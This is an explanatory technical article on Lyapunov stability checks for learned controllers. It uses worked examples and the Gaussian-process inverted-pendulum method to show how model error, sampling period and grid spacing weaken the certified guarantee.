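# Lyapunov decrease conditions for learned controllers: how model error and step size weaken the stability guarantee

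## The decrease condition and the errors that affect it

A feedback controller is a rule that reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and picks the next input, such as a motor torque. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. In a learned controller, the rule comes from training, usually as a neural network, rather than from a formula derived by an engineer. Either kind of controller has to keep the plant stable, which means that a plant that starts near its intended operating point, the target, should stay near it and settle there. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving the equations of motion, by finding an energy-like function of the state and showing that it always decreases.

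### The theorem and its level sets

Digital controllers act in steps, so the version of Lyapunov's result that matters here is the discrete-time one. Write x for the state, measured so that the target is x = 0. Write π for the controller, which machine-learning researchers call the policy, and f for the dynamics, so that the next state is f(x, π(x)). A Lyapunov function V is a continuous function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The decrease condition is

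V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

A level set is the set of all states where V is at most some value c. If V is shaped like a bowl, the level set is the area of floor beneath the part of the bowl up to height c. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the theorem in this form: if the dynamics are suitably continuous and the decrease condition holds throughout a level set, that level set is a region of attraction, meaning that a plant that starts inside it never leaves and converges to the target.

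A state with V at most c has a successor with V below c, so the plant stays inside the region where V is at most c. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the argument for convergence. V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Suppose that limit is 0.5. Then the plant stays in the set of states where V lies between 0.5 and its starting value. This set is closed and bounded, and the one-step drop in V is continuous and positive on it, so the drop has a smallest value above zero. If V falls by at least that much at every step, it must drop below 0.5 after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other positive limit, so V approaches zero, and V is zero only at the target. Without continuity, the drops could shrink toward zero and V could level off before the plant reaches the target.

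The theorem applies to a level set of V, not to any region where the decrease condition has been checked. Consider a plant with two state variables whose state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by a tenth at every step, with V(x) = x₁² + x₂². V falls by 19 per cent per step everywhere, but from the corner (1, 1) of the square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes, the next state is (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. A check that covered only the square would not show whether V continues to fall from there. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gives a similar counterexample, and its certified set is therefore the part of a level set that lies inside the checked box. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) choose c by taking an outer region large enough to contain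 every possible next state, finding the lowest value of V in the strip between the checked region and the outer one, and keeping c below that value. For the rotating plant the lowest value is 1, so any disc centred on the origin with radius less than 1 satisfies this condition.

The theorem is useful for computation because its decrease condition concerns only a single step. Convergence is a claim about infinitely many steps from infinitely many starting states, and a simulation can try only finitely many of either. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the decrease condition replaces a much harder test for convergence, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) relies on the same fact to avoid reasoning about multi-step trajectories. A slightly stronger condition also bounds how fast V decreases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier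 alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires V to lose at least a fixed fraction κ of its value per step. With κ = 0.1, the value in the paper's worked example, V is below one per cent of its initial value after 44 steps.

The decrease condition must hold for every x, but a computer cannot check every x individually. The usual solution is to use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change of input: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region. If V has the constant L_V = 4, two states 0.01 apart differ in V by at most 0.04, so the value of V at one state bounds its values at nearby states. The constant depends on both the function and the region. For example, V(x) = x² has the constant 4 between −2 and 2 but no finite constant on the whole line. The dynamics and the policy have their own constants, L_f and L_π. Berkenkamp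 and colleagues assume that all of these constants exist because, in a discontinuous system, a slight change of policy could produce drastically different behaviour.

### What a neural network changes

The decrease condition is easy to verify when both the controller and the plant are linear. The next state is Ax for some matrix A, and the target is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. In that case, solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, with any positive definite Q, gives a Lyapunov function xᵀPx that decreases at every state except the target.

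No such equation exists for a neural network. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, note that the stability conditions become non-convex, so the standard convex optimisation tools of control theory cannot be used. They add that training uses finitely many samples, while stability has to hold over a continuous domain. For example, the training objective of Ledesma Martin and Pauli penalises every sampled state at which V fails to fall, so a penalty of zero guarantees the condition only at those samples. Two of their architectures make V positive away from the target by construction, which leaves only the decrease condition to verify. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), most learning-based controllers have no formal stability guarantee.

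Often the dynamics f are also estimated from data, so a decrease condition correctly proved for the estimate may not hold for the plant.

### Two meanings of discretisation

Papers on this subject use "discretisation" for two unrelated operations. Discretising time means describing a continuously moving plant by its states at regular instants, separated by the sampling period h. Discretising the state space means picking a finite grid of states at which to evaluate the decrease condition. The grid spacing τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Refining one discretisation does not reduce the error from the other. For example, adding grid points does not correct a formula for the next state that leaves out how the plant moves during h.

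Like the word "discretization", the symbols vary in meaning between papers. Berkenkamp and colleagues use "discretization" for the grid and h for a prior model of the plant. In *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems* (Nešić and Teel, 2004), T is the sampling period and h is the step of a numerical integration routine. From here on, h is the sampling period and τ is the grid spacing.

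### Three gaps between the check and the plant

The theorem applies to a discrete-time plant and requires the Lyapunov function to decrease from every state in the level set to the true next state. A check on a learned controller differs from the theorem on each of these points, and each difference requires some extra decrease on the model, called the margin.

The plant's next state can differ from the model's prediction by up to ε, so V may decrease at the predicted state but increase at the real one. The bound ε may itself be uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is within a fixed multiple of that uncertainty everywhere at once, so their stability guarantee also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Hu and colleagues make a stronger assumption about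 the plant, that its rate of change is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients. Clean and sufficiently varied data then determine the plant exactly, and ε is zero. With perturbed data, they have to require V to decrease for every model that fits the measurements. An error of constant size does the most harm close to the target, where V is already small and has little room to decrease.

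The check covers only some states. A grid with points 0.02 apart, from −1 to 1, has 101 points for one state variable, about 10,000 for two and 104 million for four, so nobody can make τ very small for a plant with many variables. Automated verifiers instead divide the region into cells and compute, for each cell, an upper bound on the change in V at every state inside it. If the bound is negative, Ledesma Martin and Pauli count the whole cell as verified. This covers every state, but the bound lies above the true worst case, sometimes far above, so the decrease in V must also be large enough to cover that gap.

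A digital controller normally uses a zero-order hold, which *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) describes as computing the input at the start of each sampling interval and keeping it constant to the end. The plant's state keeps changing during the interval, so the input becomes out of date. For example, the plant dx/dt = −x + u settles without feedback. With the strong feedback u = −30x applied continuously, x decays very fast. If each input is held for h = 0.1 seconds, x overshoots zero, and each period multiplies it by −1.95, so its magnitude keeps growing. At h = 0.05 the factor is −0.51 and the plant settles. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) uses the same effect to explain why sampled control needs its own theory.

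Checking the decrease condition on the exact sampled model, the true map from one sampled state to the next under a zero-order hold, would reveal the failure at h = 0.1. For nonlinear plants that map is usually impossible to compute, even when the differential equation is known, so designers use approximations. The most common is the Euler model, in which the next state equals the present state plus h times the present rate of change. Nešić and Teel construct controllers that, at every sampling period, stabilise such an approximation but destabilise the real plant. Even the exact sampled model describes the state only at the sampling instants, so the behaviour between them needs a separate bound. Nešić, Teel and Kokotović (2000), in *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, obtain one when the control inputs stay bounded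 as the sampling period shrinks.

### Asymptotic and practical stability

These gaps also affect which kind of stability a proof can establish. Asymptotic stability has two parts. First, for every distance r > 0, there is a distance s > 0 such that a plant starting within s of the target always stays within r of it. Second, a plant that starts close enough to the target converges to it. For an operator, this means that a small enough disturbance never grows into a large one and eventually dies out. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026) stresses that the property fixes neither a rate of convergence nor a settling time, so a plant that needs a week to recover can qualify.

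Practical stability allows for a remainder. In the definition of Nešić and colleagues, adapted to the present notation, the state after k steps satisfies

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, kh) + R,

where β is a bound that shrinks to zero as time passes, and any R > 0 is achievable with a small enough sampling period. The operator of a hovering drone learns from this that the drone will end up within, say, two centimetres of its set point and stay there. Inside those two centimetres it may drift or circle indefinitely. That is often good enough, though the promise that R can be as small as one likes is worth less than it sounds once the hardware has fixed h and the data have fixed ε. The two can also trade off against each other. In *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (2026) the remainder depends on the error of a neural network, and weaker guarantees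 on the sampling times call for a more accurate network. Bingöl, auditing published controllers one by one, finds that estimation and approximation errors often turn an exact guarantee into a practical one.

The method of checking can have the same effect even when the model is perfect. Near the target the decrease is too small for a numerical solver to resolve, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small ball around it. They acknowledge that this can support practical stability but does not establish asymptotic stability. A numerical tolerance also weakens the guarantee. In the example code of Li and colleagues, the verifier accepts a state if V at the next step is below 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001. Applying that inequality repeatedly guarantees only that V falls toward 0.00001, ten times the tolerance, and not that it falls further. Hu and colleagues recover asymptotic stability by treating the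 inner ball separately, with a linear approximation of the plant around the target.

### What a passed check proves, and what a failed one does not

All the checks discussed here are sufficient and conservative. If the bounds used in a check (ε and the Lipschitz constants) are correct, passing it proves the kind of stability that the check supports. A failed check proves nothing about the plant, because the cause may be a bad controller, a grid that is too coarse, an error bound that is too pessimistic, or the wrong choice of V.

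It is easy to choose a V that fails the decrease check even though the system is stable. Consider a plant that moves from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), and so reaches the target at (0, 0) in at most two steps from anywhere. V = x₁² + x₂² fails the check because it rises from 1 to 4 on the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0), but V = x₁² + 5x₂² passes. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Falsified" means only that the verifier found a state at which this V does not fall enough, and "unknown" means that the time budget ran out first. Bof and colleagues prove a converse, that a smooth system which converges exponentially fast always has a Lyapunov function near the target, but an engineer still has to find that function.

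A conservative check can reject controllers that are stable, as in an example that *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) takes from earlier work. The plant is x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), whose state doubles at every step without control. The controller minimises a running cost in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future costs count. Exact calculation shows that the controlled plant is stable if and only if γ exceeds 1/3, but a standard Lyapunov test, built from the controller's own cost function plus a correction term, passes only when γ exceeds 0.8090. At γ = 0.5 the test fails, even though the controller shrinks the state by 28 per cent at every step and x² would serve as a Lyapunov function. The paper lowers the threshold to 0.6229 by requiring decrease in a weighted average over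 two steps, which still excludes almost half of the discount factors that give a stable system.

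## The full inequality worked for a one-dimensional plant

A single inequality, derived in four steps, gives the margin that covers all three gaps. A plant with one state variable then illustrates how much margin each term requires, because in that case we can compare the bounds with the true answer.

### Deriving the inequality

For any state x in the level set, let y be the nearest grid state, at most τ away. Let F(x) be the true state one sampling period after x, with the input held at π(x). The theorem requires V(F(x)) to be below V(x). The designer approximates F(y) by M(y), an Euler step that uses a learned formula for the plant's rate of change. To separate the error in the learned formula from the error of the Euler step, let E(y) be the Euler step that uses the plant's true rate of change.

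The check evaluates V(M(y)) − V(y). Four substitutions turn this into V(F(x)) − V(x), and the Lipschitz constants bound how much each substitution can add to the difference.

1. Replace M(y) with E(y). The two differ by at most the model error ε, so V changes by at most L_V ε.
2. Replace E(y) with F(y). Their distance is the sampling error, written η(y), so V changes by at most L_V η(y).
3. Replace F(y) with F(x). The states y and x differ by at most τ and the inputs π(y) and π(x) by at most L_π τ, which makes (L_π + 1)τ in total. The next states then differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and V by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ.
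4. Replace V(y) with V(x), which adds at most L_V τ.

Adding these up gives

V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ [V(M(y)) − V(y)] + L_V ε + L_Δ τ + L_V η(y),

where L_Δ = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

If the right-hand side is negative at every grid state that is nearest to some x in the level set, then V falls on the real plant at every state in that set except the target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues bound the model error and the grid error in the same way, and L_Δ is the constant in their 2017 theorem. Their inequality has no sampling term because they learn a model of the next state directly from sampled measurements. Their ε therefore already includes any integration error, and a separate η would count it twice. The designer does not know the true map F, so the value of its constant L_f has to come from an assumption about the plant.

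### The sampling period

The example plant is dx/dt = x + u. Without control, its state grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every second. The policy u = −3x makes the rate of change −2x, so under continuous feedback the state would decay to zero. The Lyapunov function is V = |x|, which has L_V = 1, and the region is |x| ≤ 1, a level set of V.

Under a zero-order hold the input stays at −3x₀ for the whole period while x moves away from x₀. Solving dx/dt = x − 3x₀ gives the exact sampled model, and one Euler step gives the approximation:

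exact: x(h) = (3 − 2e^h) x₀

Euler: x(h) ≈ (1 − 2h) x₀

At h = 0.8 the Euler factor is −0.6, so the state of the Euler model changes sign and shrinks by 40 per cent at every step, and the decrease condition holds everywhere. The exact factor for the plant is −1.45. If the plant starts at 0.1, its state alternates in sign, grows at every step and leaves the region at the seventh. V falls on the Euler model for every h below 1, but on the plant only for h below ln 2, about 0.69. A designer who checks only the Euler model will therefore approve an unstable loop for any h between ln 2 and 1.

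The sampling term corrects this mistake. The difference between the exact and Euler factors gives η(y) = 2(e^h − 1 − h)|y|, which is close to h²|y| when h is small. It scales as h² because the state moves a distance proportional to h during the hold, which shifts its rate of change by an amount proportional to h, and that shift acts for a time h. At h = 0.1 the error is 0.0103|y|. At h = 0.8 it is 0.85|y|, and adding it to the Euler value of 0.6|y| gives 1.45|y|, so the controller fails the inequality. For every h of 0.5 or more, the sum equals the true size of the next state, so the inequality gives exactly ln 2 as the limit on h. For shorter periods the inequality is slightly conservative. At h = 0.1 it bounds the next state by 0.810|x|, while the true size is 0.790|x|.

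Without a formula for F, the designer needs a bound on η. *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2021) uses a bound of the form h·ρ(h), where ρ(h) shrinks to zero with h. This bound holds if the inputs stay bounded and the rate of change is Lipschitz. The paper also simulates a three-variable plant at h = 0.2 with two controllers built from the same V. The first picks the smallest input that makes V decrease fast enough at the instant of sampling, and it fails to stabilise the plant. The second requires the value of V predicted by the Euler model to be lower at the end of the period, and it stabilises the plant.

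A bound like h·ρ(h) is the same for all states in a region, so using it can weaken the stability guarantee. In the example, the largest sampling error on |x| ≤ 1 at h = 0.1 is 0.0103. Suppose the designer knows only this number and not that the error shrinks with |x|. The modelled decrease of 0.2|x| then exceeds the bound only for |x| above 0.052, so the proof yields only practical stability, even though the real loop converges to zero.

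Long time steps can also cause the search for V to return an invalid function. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) fits formulas for V to trajectories five time units long and approximates the rate of change of V by differences between successive points. With five points, one time unit apart, the solver took 0.1 seconds and returned a function that was not a valid Lyapunov function on the whole domain. With 20 points, the solver took longer but returned a valid function.

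### Model error per step and per second

Now suppose the designer has learned the formula x + u from data and knows only that it puts the next state within ε = 0.01 of the truth, apart from the Euler error. Leave the grid aside for the moment and take h = 0.1. The inequality guarantees a decrease if

−0.2|x| + 0.01 + 0.0103|x| < 0,

which holds for |x| above 0.053. From any state inside that radius, the next state has size at most 0.810 × 0.053 + 0.01, which is again 0.053. The plant therefore converges to the interval from −0.053 to 0.053 and stays there, which is practical stability.

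Little of that radius comes from loose bounds. The designer can't rule out a plant whose next state is always 0.01 higher than the exact sampled model predicts. That plant settles at 0.048, so no proof based on what the designer knows could guarantee convergence to zero.

If ε stays at 0.01 per step, a faster controller does worse, even though the shorter period reduces the sampling error. At h = 0.01 the sampling error is negligible, but the radius grows to 0.50. At h = 0.005 the radius exceeds 1, so the check passes nowhere in the region. The table compares this case with a model whose rate of change is wrong by at most 0.1.

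| Sampling period h | Radius if the error is 0.01 per step | Radius if the error is 0.1 in the rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| 0.005 | above 1 | 0.050 |

The results differ because V can fall less during a shorter step. The controller removes about 20 per cent of |x| per step at h = 0.1, but only 2 per cent at h = 0.01. The error allowance stays at 0.01 per step, so over one second it adds up to 0.1 at h = 0.1 and to 1 at h = 0.01. An error of 0.01 in the next state after 0.01 seconds means an error of 1 in the rate of change, and a plant with a constant error of that size does settle near 0.5.

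An error of 0.1 in the rate has a different effect because it accumulates over the period. It displaces the next state by at most 0.1(e^h − 1), or roughly 0.1h when h is small. As h shrinks, the error and the decrease shrink together, and their ratio approaches 0.1/2 = 0.05.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang et al., 2025) proves both results in general form, for controllers designed on a compressed version of the state. In continuous time, if V decays on the model at a rate of at least ρV and the model's rate of change is wrong by at most γ, the plant converges to the set where V ≤ L_V γ/ρ. In discrete time, if each step on the model leaves at most a fraction q of V and the model's predicted next state is wrong by at most γ, the plant converges to the set where V ≤ L_V γ/(1 − q). In the example, the first formula gives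 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the second gives 0.01/(1 − 0.810) = 0.053. Shortening the period h pushes q toward 1, so the second bound grows without limit unless γ falls at least as fast as h.

Whether γ falls depends on how the designer obtained the model. Suppose a sensor is accurate to 0.005 and the designer estimates the rate of change by dividing the difference between two successive readings by h. The two reading errors can add up to 0.01, so the estimated rate can be wrong by 0.01/h. That is 0.1 at h = 0.1 and 1 at h = 0.01, which is the bad column of the table. Averaging over many readings reduces the error, but running the controller faster does not by itself improve a bound on individual predictions that comes from sensor resolution.

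A related problem arises when engineers estimate linear models from recorded inputs and outputs. Maruta and Sugie (2025), in *Fast Sampling for System Identification*, explain why textbooks advise sampling at about ten times the plant's bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which it responds. When samples are very close together, successive values are almost identical, and a regression that predicts each one from the last few cannot separate their effects. The poles of the fitted model, which determine how fast its state grows or decays per step, all approach 1.

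Maruta and Sugie avoid this by passing the records through a filter that does not depend on h and then fitting the differential equation itself. The variance of the estimated parameters falls in proportion to h, provided the total noise energy over the experiment stays bounded. Sampling a hundred times faster would therefore make the typical parameter error ten times smaller. This favours learning the rate of change when the controller has to run fast. However, the stability proof needs a worst-case bound, which a variance does not provide.

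With a fixed error per step, the radius in this example is smallest at a sampling period of h = 0.5. At longer periods, the Euler model overshoots zero, the remaining decrease shrinks, and the radius grows without limit as h approaches ln 2. Few engineers would run this loop at h = 0.5, since the plant drifts a long way between samples. But the calculation shows that sampling as fast as the hardware allows is a poor choice when ε is a fixed number per step.

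### The grid and the composed constant

The grid term needs L_f. For the example the exact next state is e^h x + (e^h − 1)u, so at h = 0.1 it changes by at most 1.105 per unit of combined change in state and input. The policy has L_π = 3. Therefore

L_Δ = 1 × 1.105 × (3 + 1) + 1 = 5.42.

On the exact sampled model, V changes by −0.21|x| per step, so the true Lipschitz constant of this change is 0.21. The composed constant is about 26 times too large because it adds the effects of the plant's growth and the policy's correction on the next state, although the correction is meant to cancel the growth. It also adds the variation of V before the step to the variation after it, although the two largely cancel when subtracted.

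With ε = 0.01 and h = 0.1, a grid state y passes if 0.190|y| exceeds 0.01 + L_Δ τ. The next table gives the smallest |y| that passes for three grids and three values of L_Δ. The middle value, 1.79, comes from treating plant and policy as a single function that multiplies the state by 0.79, so L_Δ = 0.79 + 1.

| Grid spacing τ | Grid points | Constant 5.42 | Constant 1.79 | Constant 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
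| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.064 |
| 0.04 | 26 | nowhere | 0.43 | 0.097 |

At τ = 0.04 the composed constant requires a margin of 0.227, but V falls by at most 0.2 on the model in the region. Every grid state therefore fails the check, although the loop is stable and the plant ends up within 0.053 of the target. The same happens for any τ above 0.033. In one dimension a finer grid solves this easily, since checking a thousand points takes almost no computation. With several state variables, a constant 26 times too large can make the check infeasible. Even an infinitely fine grid would leave the radius of 0.053 that the model error causes.

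Despite this, the composed constant is still used, because a designer can compute its factors separately. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) uses the same expression, written L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1), for plants with random disturbances, where V must fall on average. Its verifier tests the decrease only in grid cells that contain a state with V at or above a threshold. In the example with τ = 0.001, that threshold would have to be at least about 0.081.

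*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), a study of power supplies for electric railways, requires the rate of change of V at each grid state to be below −K times the spacing. Its constant, K = L_V (1 + L_f), has the same form as the 1.79 above and uses one L_f for the whole system. The paper estimates both factors. Overestimating them only uses more grid points than necessary, but underestimating them can let the check pass where V rises.

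### Why constant errors defeat the check near the target

A finer grid and a better constant shrink the radius, but not to zero while ε is a fixed positive number. V is never negative, so it cannot fall by more than its current value. At any state where V(x) is at most L_V ε, the margin is at least as large as the largest possible decrease, so the check fails for every policy, even one that reaches the target in a single step. In the example, this rules out a proof for |x| ≤ 0.01. The actual policy removes only a fifth of |x| per step, so its radius is about five times as large.

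The grid term L_Δ τ has the same effect because it is constant. Even with a perfect model, the example fails below 0.029 at τ = 0.001.

An error that shrinks in proportion to |x| need not do this. If the model's next state is wrong by at most 0.1|x|, the inequality at h = 0.1 becomes

−0.2|x| + 0.1|x| + 0.0103|x| < 0,

which holds for every x other than zero. As long as the check covers every state, it proves asymptotic stability. Any proportional error below 0.19|x| would do. The trade-off with the sampling period remains, since at h = 0.01 the limit drops to about 0.02|x| per step.

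Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Model Predictive Control*, use this distinction in a proof for a controller that re-optimises a plan at every step and applies only its first input. They bound the model error both by a constant and by c_x‖x‖ + c_u‖u‖, which is zero at the target. The proportional bound lets them prove asymptotic stability. For the policy u = −3x, it equals (c_x + 3c_u)|x|, so the example would need c_x + 3c_u below 0.19. The constant bound can be tighter far from the target, and a designer may use whichever is smaller at each state. For instance, if the error is at most 0.1|x| and also at most 0.01, the proportional bound is smaller up to |x| = 0.1 and the constant bound is smaller beyond that.

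Schimperna and colleagues obtain a proportional bound by making the model exact at the target. They include the target among the data points and set the predicted motion there to zero instead of estimating it from measurements. The remaining error comes from wrong slopes and shrinks as the state and input approach zero.

This works only if the plant rests at the target when the input is zero. Maruta and Sugie point out that mechanical systems often have a roughly constant disturbance at the input, such as friction. In the example, a constant disturbance d would make the plant settle at d/2 under continuous feedback. A model forced to predict no motion at zero would then be wrong at that point, and the proportional bound would be false.

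The choice of V also affects whether the check passes. The example uses |x|, which has the same slope at every distance from the target. Many designers prefer x², which has L_V = 2 on the region but is almost flat near zero. On the Euler model at h = 0.1, x² falls by 0.36x² per step. With the regional constant, a proportional error of 0.1|x| gives an error term of 0.2|x|, which is more than 0.36x² whenever |x| is below 0.56. The check fails there, even though the error is proportional and x² does fall, because it uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole region. Factoring a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b), where a and b are the predicted and true next states, gives a sharper bound. The error term is then at most 0.17x², and the check passes everywhere. Schimperna and colleagues use the same factorisation, since their V is a sum of squares.

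The grid term needs a similar repair, with the points placed more densely toward the target. *Koopman--Lyapunov and Koopman--Riccati Controller Synthesis* (2026) assumes that every state x has a sample point within a distance r|x|. The error from unchecked states is then only a small proportion of the decrease, if the decrease is large enough relative to r. In the example with a perfect model, r = 0.03 is small enough even with the constant of 5.42. About 230 points spaced this way are enough to prove that V falls at every state of size between 0.001 and 1, whereas an even grid would need about 29,000. Covering every state down to the target would take infinitely many points, so a finite grid always leaves a small interval around zero that needs a separate argument.

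## An inverted pendulum with a Gaussian-process model: checking a grid of states

The one-dimensional example used the same error bound ε everywhere. A model learned from data is usually accurate near its measurements and poor far from them, so a single ε has to be as large as the worst error in the region. In their 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the bound vary with the state and turned the decrease condition into a test that a computer can run on a learned policy. Their test case is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at the lower end has to keep upright. Its state is an angle and an angular velocity. The motor is too weak to bring the rod back from a large angle, so even the best policy has a limited region of attraction, and the pendulum falls if the learning algorithm lets the state leave that region.

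### A model error that depends on the state

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It treats the function's values at any set of states as random numbers with a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at x and x′ are related. Given some measurements, the usual formulas for normal distributions yield a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. For a single measurement y at state x₁, with noise of variance s², they are

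μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²).

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and s = 0.1. Before the measurement, σ is 1 at every state. Afterwards, it is 0.10 at x₁ and 0.61 at a state where k(x, x₁) = 0.8. It stays close to 1 where k(x, x₁) is close to zero.

The Gaussian process describes only the difference between the plant and a prior model, which is an engineer's approximate equations of motion. Far from the data, the prediction therefore matches the prior model's, with wide uncertainty.

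After n measurements, the error bound at state x and input u is β_n σ_n(x, u), which replaces ε. The multiplier β_n must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all states, inputs and n at once. Its value depends on how rough the unknown function can be. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier version of the method for continuous time. It measures roughness by the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm and assumes that the designer knows an upper bound B on this norm. Its multiplier is the square root of 2B + 300γ_n log³(n/δ), where γ_n is the most information that n measurements can give about the function. The multiplier grows with n, but for many common kernels γ_n grows more slowly than n, so well-chosen measurements still reduce the error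 bound.

### The test at each grid state

The error bound on the next state gives an upper bound on the next value of V, which the paper calls u_n. To avoid confusion with the input u, write it as

U_n(x) = V(μ_n(x, π(x))) + L_V β_n σ_n(x, π(x)).

Theorem 2 of the paper then says the following. If

U_n(x) < V(x) − L_Δ τ

at every grid state in a level set, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls on the real plant from every state in that level set, and the level set is a region of attraction. This is the inequality of the previous section with β_n σ_n(x, π(x)) as the model error and no separate sampling term. As before, the check must include any grid state just outside the level set that is the nearest one to a state inside it.

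If a grid state has V(x) = 0.50 and a predicted next value of 0.38, with L_V = 2, β_n = 2, σ_n = 0.01, L_Δ = 10 and τ = 0.01, then U_n is 0.42. The test requires a value below 0.40, so the state fails. More data could reduce σ_n to 0.004, which would lower U_n to 0.396 and let the state pass. A finer grid, with τ = 0.005, would also work, because it raises the threshold to 0.45. But if the predicted next value were 0.41, the state would fail on the coarse grid no matter how much data confirmed the prediction.

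The probability 1 − δ applies to the model's confidence bound, not to individual runs of the controller. If the bound holds everywhere, every trajectory that starts in the certified set converges; otherwise, the theorem guarantees nothing. Running the controller for longer therefore does not make the guarantee more likely to fail.

### The states next to the target

Because V is never negative, the constant grid term makes the test fail close to the target, as in the one-dimensional example. The test fails at every grid state where V(x) ≤ L_Δ τ. At least one such state always exists, because some grid state lies within τ of the target, where V is at most L_V τ, and L_Δ is larger than L_V. Read literally, the theorem cannot certify any level set that contains this state.

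Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the designer can supply an initial policy and a small initial safe set S₀ around the target in which that policy is already known to stabilise the plant. Grid states in S₀ then count as safe without passing the test. In *inverted pendulum*, the notebook published with the 2016 paper, S₀ contains all states with angles below 5° and angular velocities below 10° per second, which is about 6,500 of the 250,000 grid states.

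The result is asymptotic stability, but it assumes stability in the region closest to the target. The 2016 paper gives one case in which this assumption holds, where the prior model is stable at the target and the model error has zero slope there, so the prior model dominates nearby. A pendulum model with the wrong mass does not meet the second condition, because its error has nonzero slope at the upright position. The initial policy may still stabilise the pendulum, but this must be shown separately. If training later changes the policy inside S₀, the assumption must also hold for the new policy.

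S₀ must contain every state where the test fails, and this region can be large. With V = x₁² + x₂², L_Δ = 10 and τ = 0.01, the test fails wherever V ≤ 0.1, which is within 0.32 of the target. Because V is quadratic, halving that radius requires dividing τ by four, which in two dimensions takes 16 times as many grid states.

Local Lipschitz constants reduce the margin near the target. The slope of this V is 2 at a distance of 1 from the target, but only 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. With the local slope, the margin becomes roughly 10‖x‖τ instead of 10τ, and the radius falls from 0.32 to about 0.1 on the same grid. The 2017 experiment uses local constants for V, and the guarantee still holds if each constant is valid for all the states to which the test applies it. A notebook in the paper's code library, *safe learning*, is less strict and uses the gradient of V at a single state as the local constant.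 For V = x² at x = 0.1 the gradient is 0.20, but with τ = 0.01 the slope reaches 0.22 among the neighbouring states, so the constant is slightly too small.

### Collecting data without leaving the certified set

The algorithm starts from the initial policy and the prior model and repeats four steps.

1. Update the policy. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the cost of control, with a penalty where the test fails. For V the paper uses the cost-to-go, the total future cost from a state. It falls along a trajectory because each step pays off part of the total.
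2. Find the largest certified level set. The program goes through the grid states in order of increasing V and stops at the first one that fails. The level c_n is the highest value of V reached before that.
3. Take a measurement. Among the states in the level set and the inputs for which the upper bound on the next V is at most c_n, the algorithm picks the pair with the widest uncertainty.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process and start again.

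The penalty in step 1 only pushes the network toward satisfying the test; the proof comes from step 2. Step 3 allows inputs that the policy would never output, including some that raise V. These inputs are safe because the next state is still in the level set, and the policy can bring the plant back from there.

A reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues objected that in reinforcement learning you can't sample a chosen state and input directly, because reaching that state may take several planned steps. The 2016 paper had already acknowledged this limitation. It assumes a method that drives the plant to any chosen state without leaving the region of attraction, and advises choosing only among states the plant can safely reach.

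The 2016 paper also proves that a variant of its algorithm finds the largest certifiable level set, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of grid states in that set and to the inverse square of the accuracy. For 40,000 grid states, a noise level of 0.05, an accuracy of 0.1 and a V with a constant of 1, the formula gives more than five million measurements, even before multiplying by β_n and γ_n. The experiments used 50 and 100 measurements. The theorem shows that exploration does not stop too early, but its formula is not a useful estimate of how much data a designer needs.

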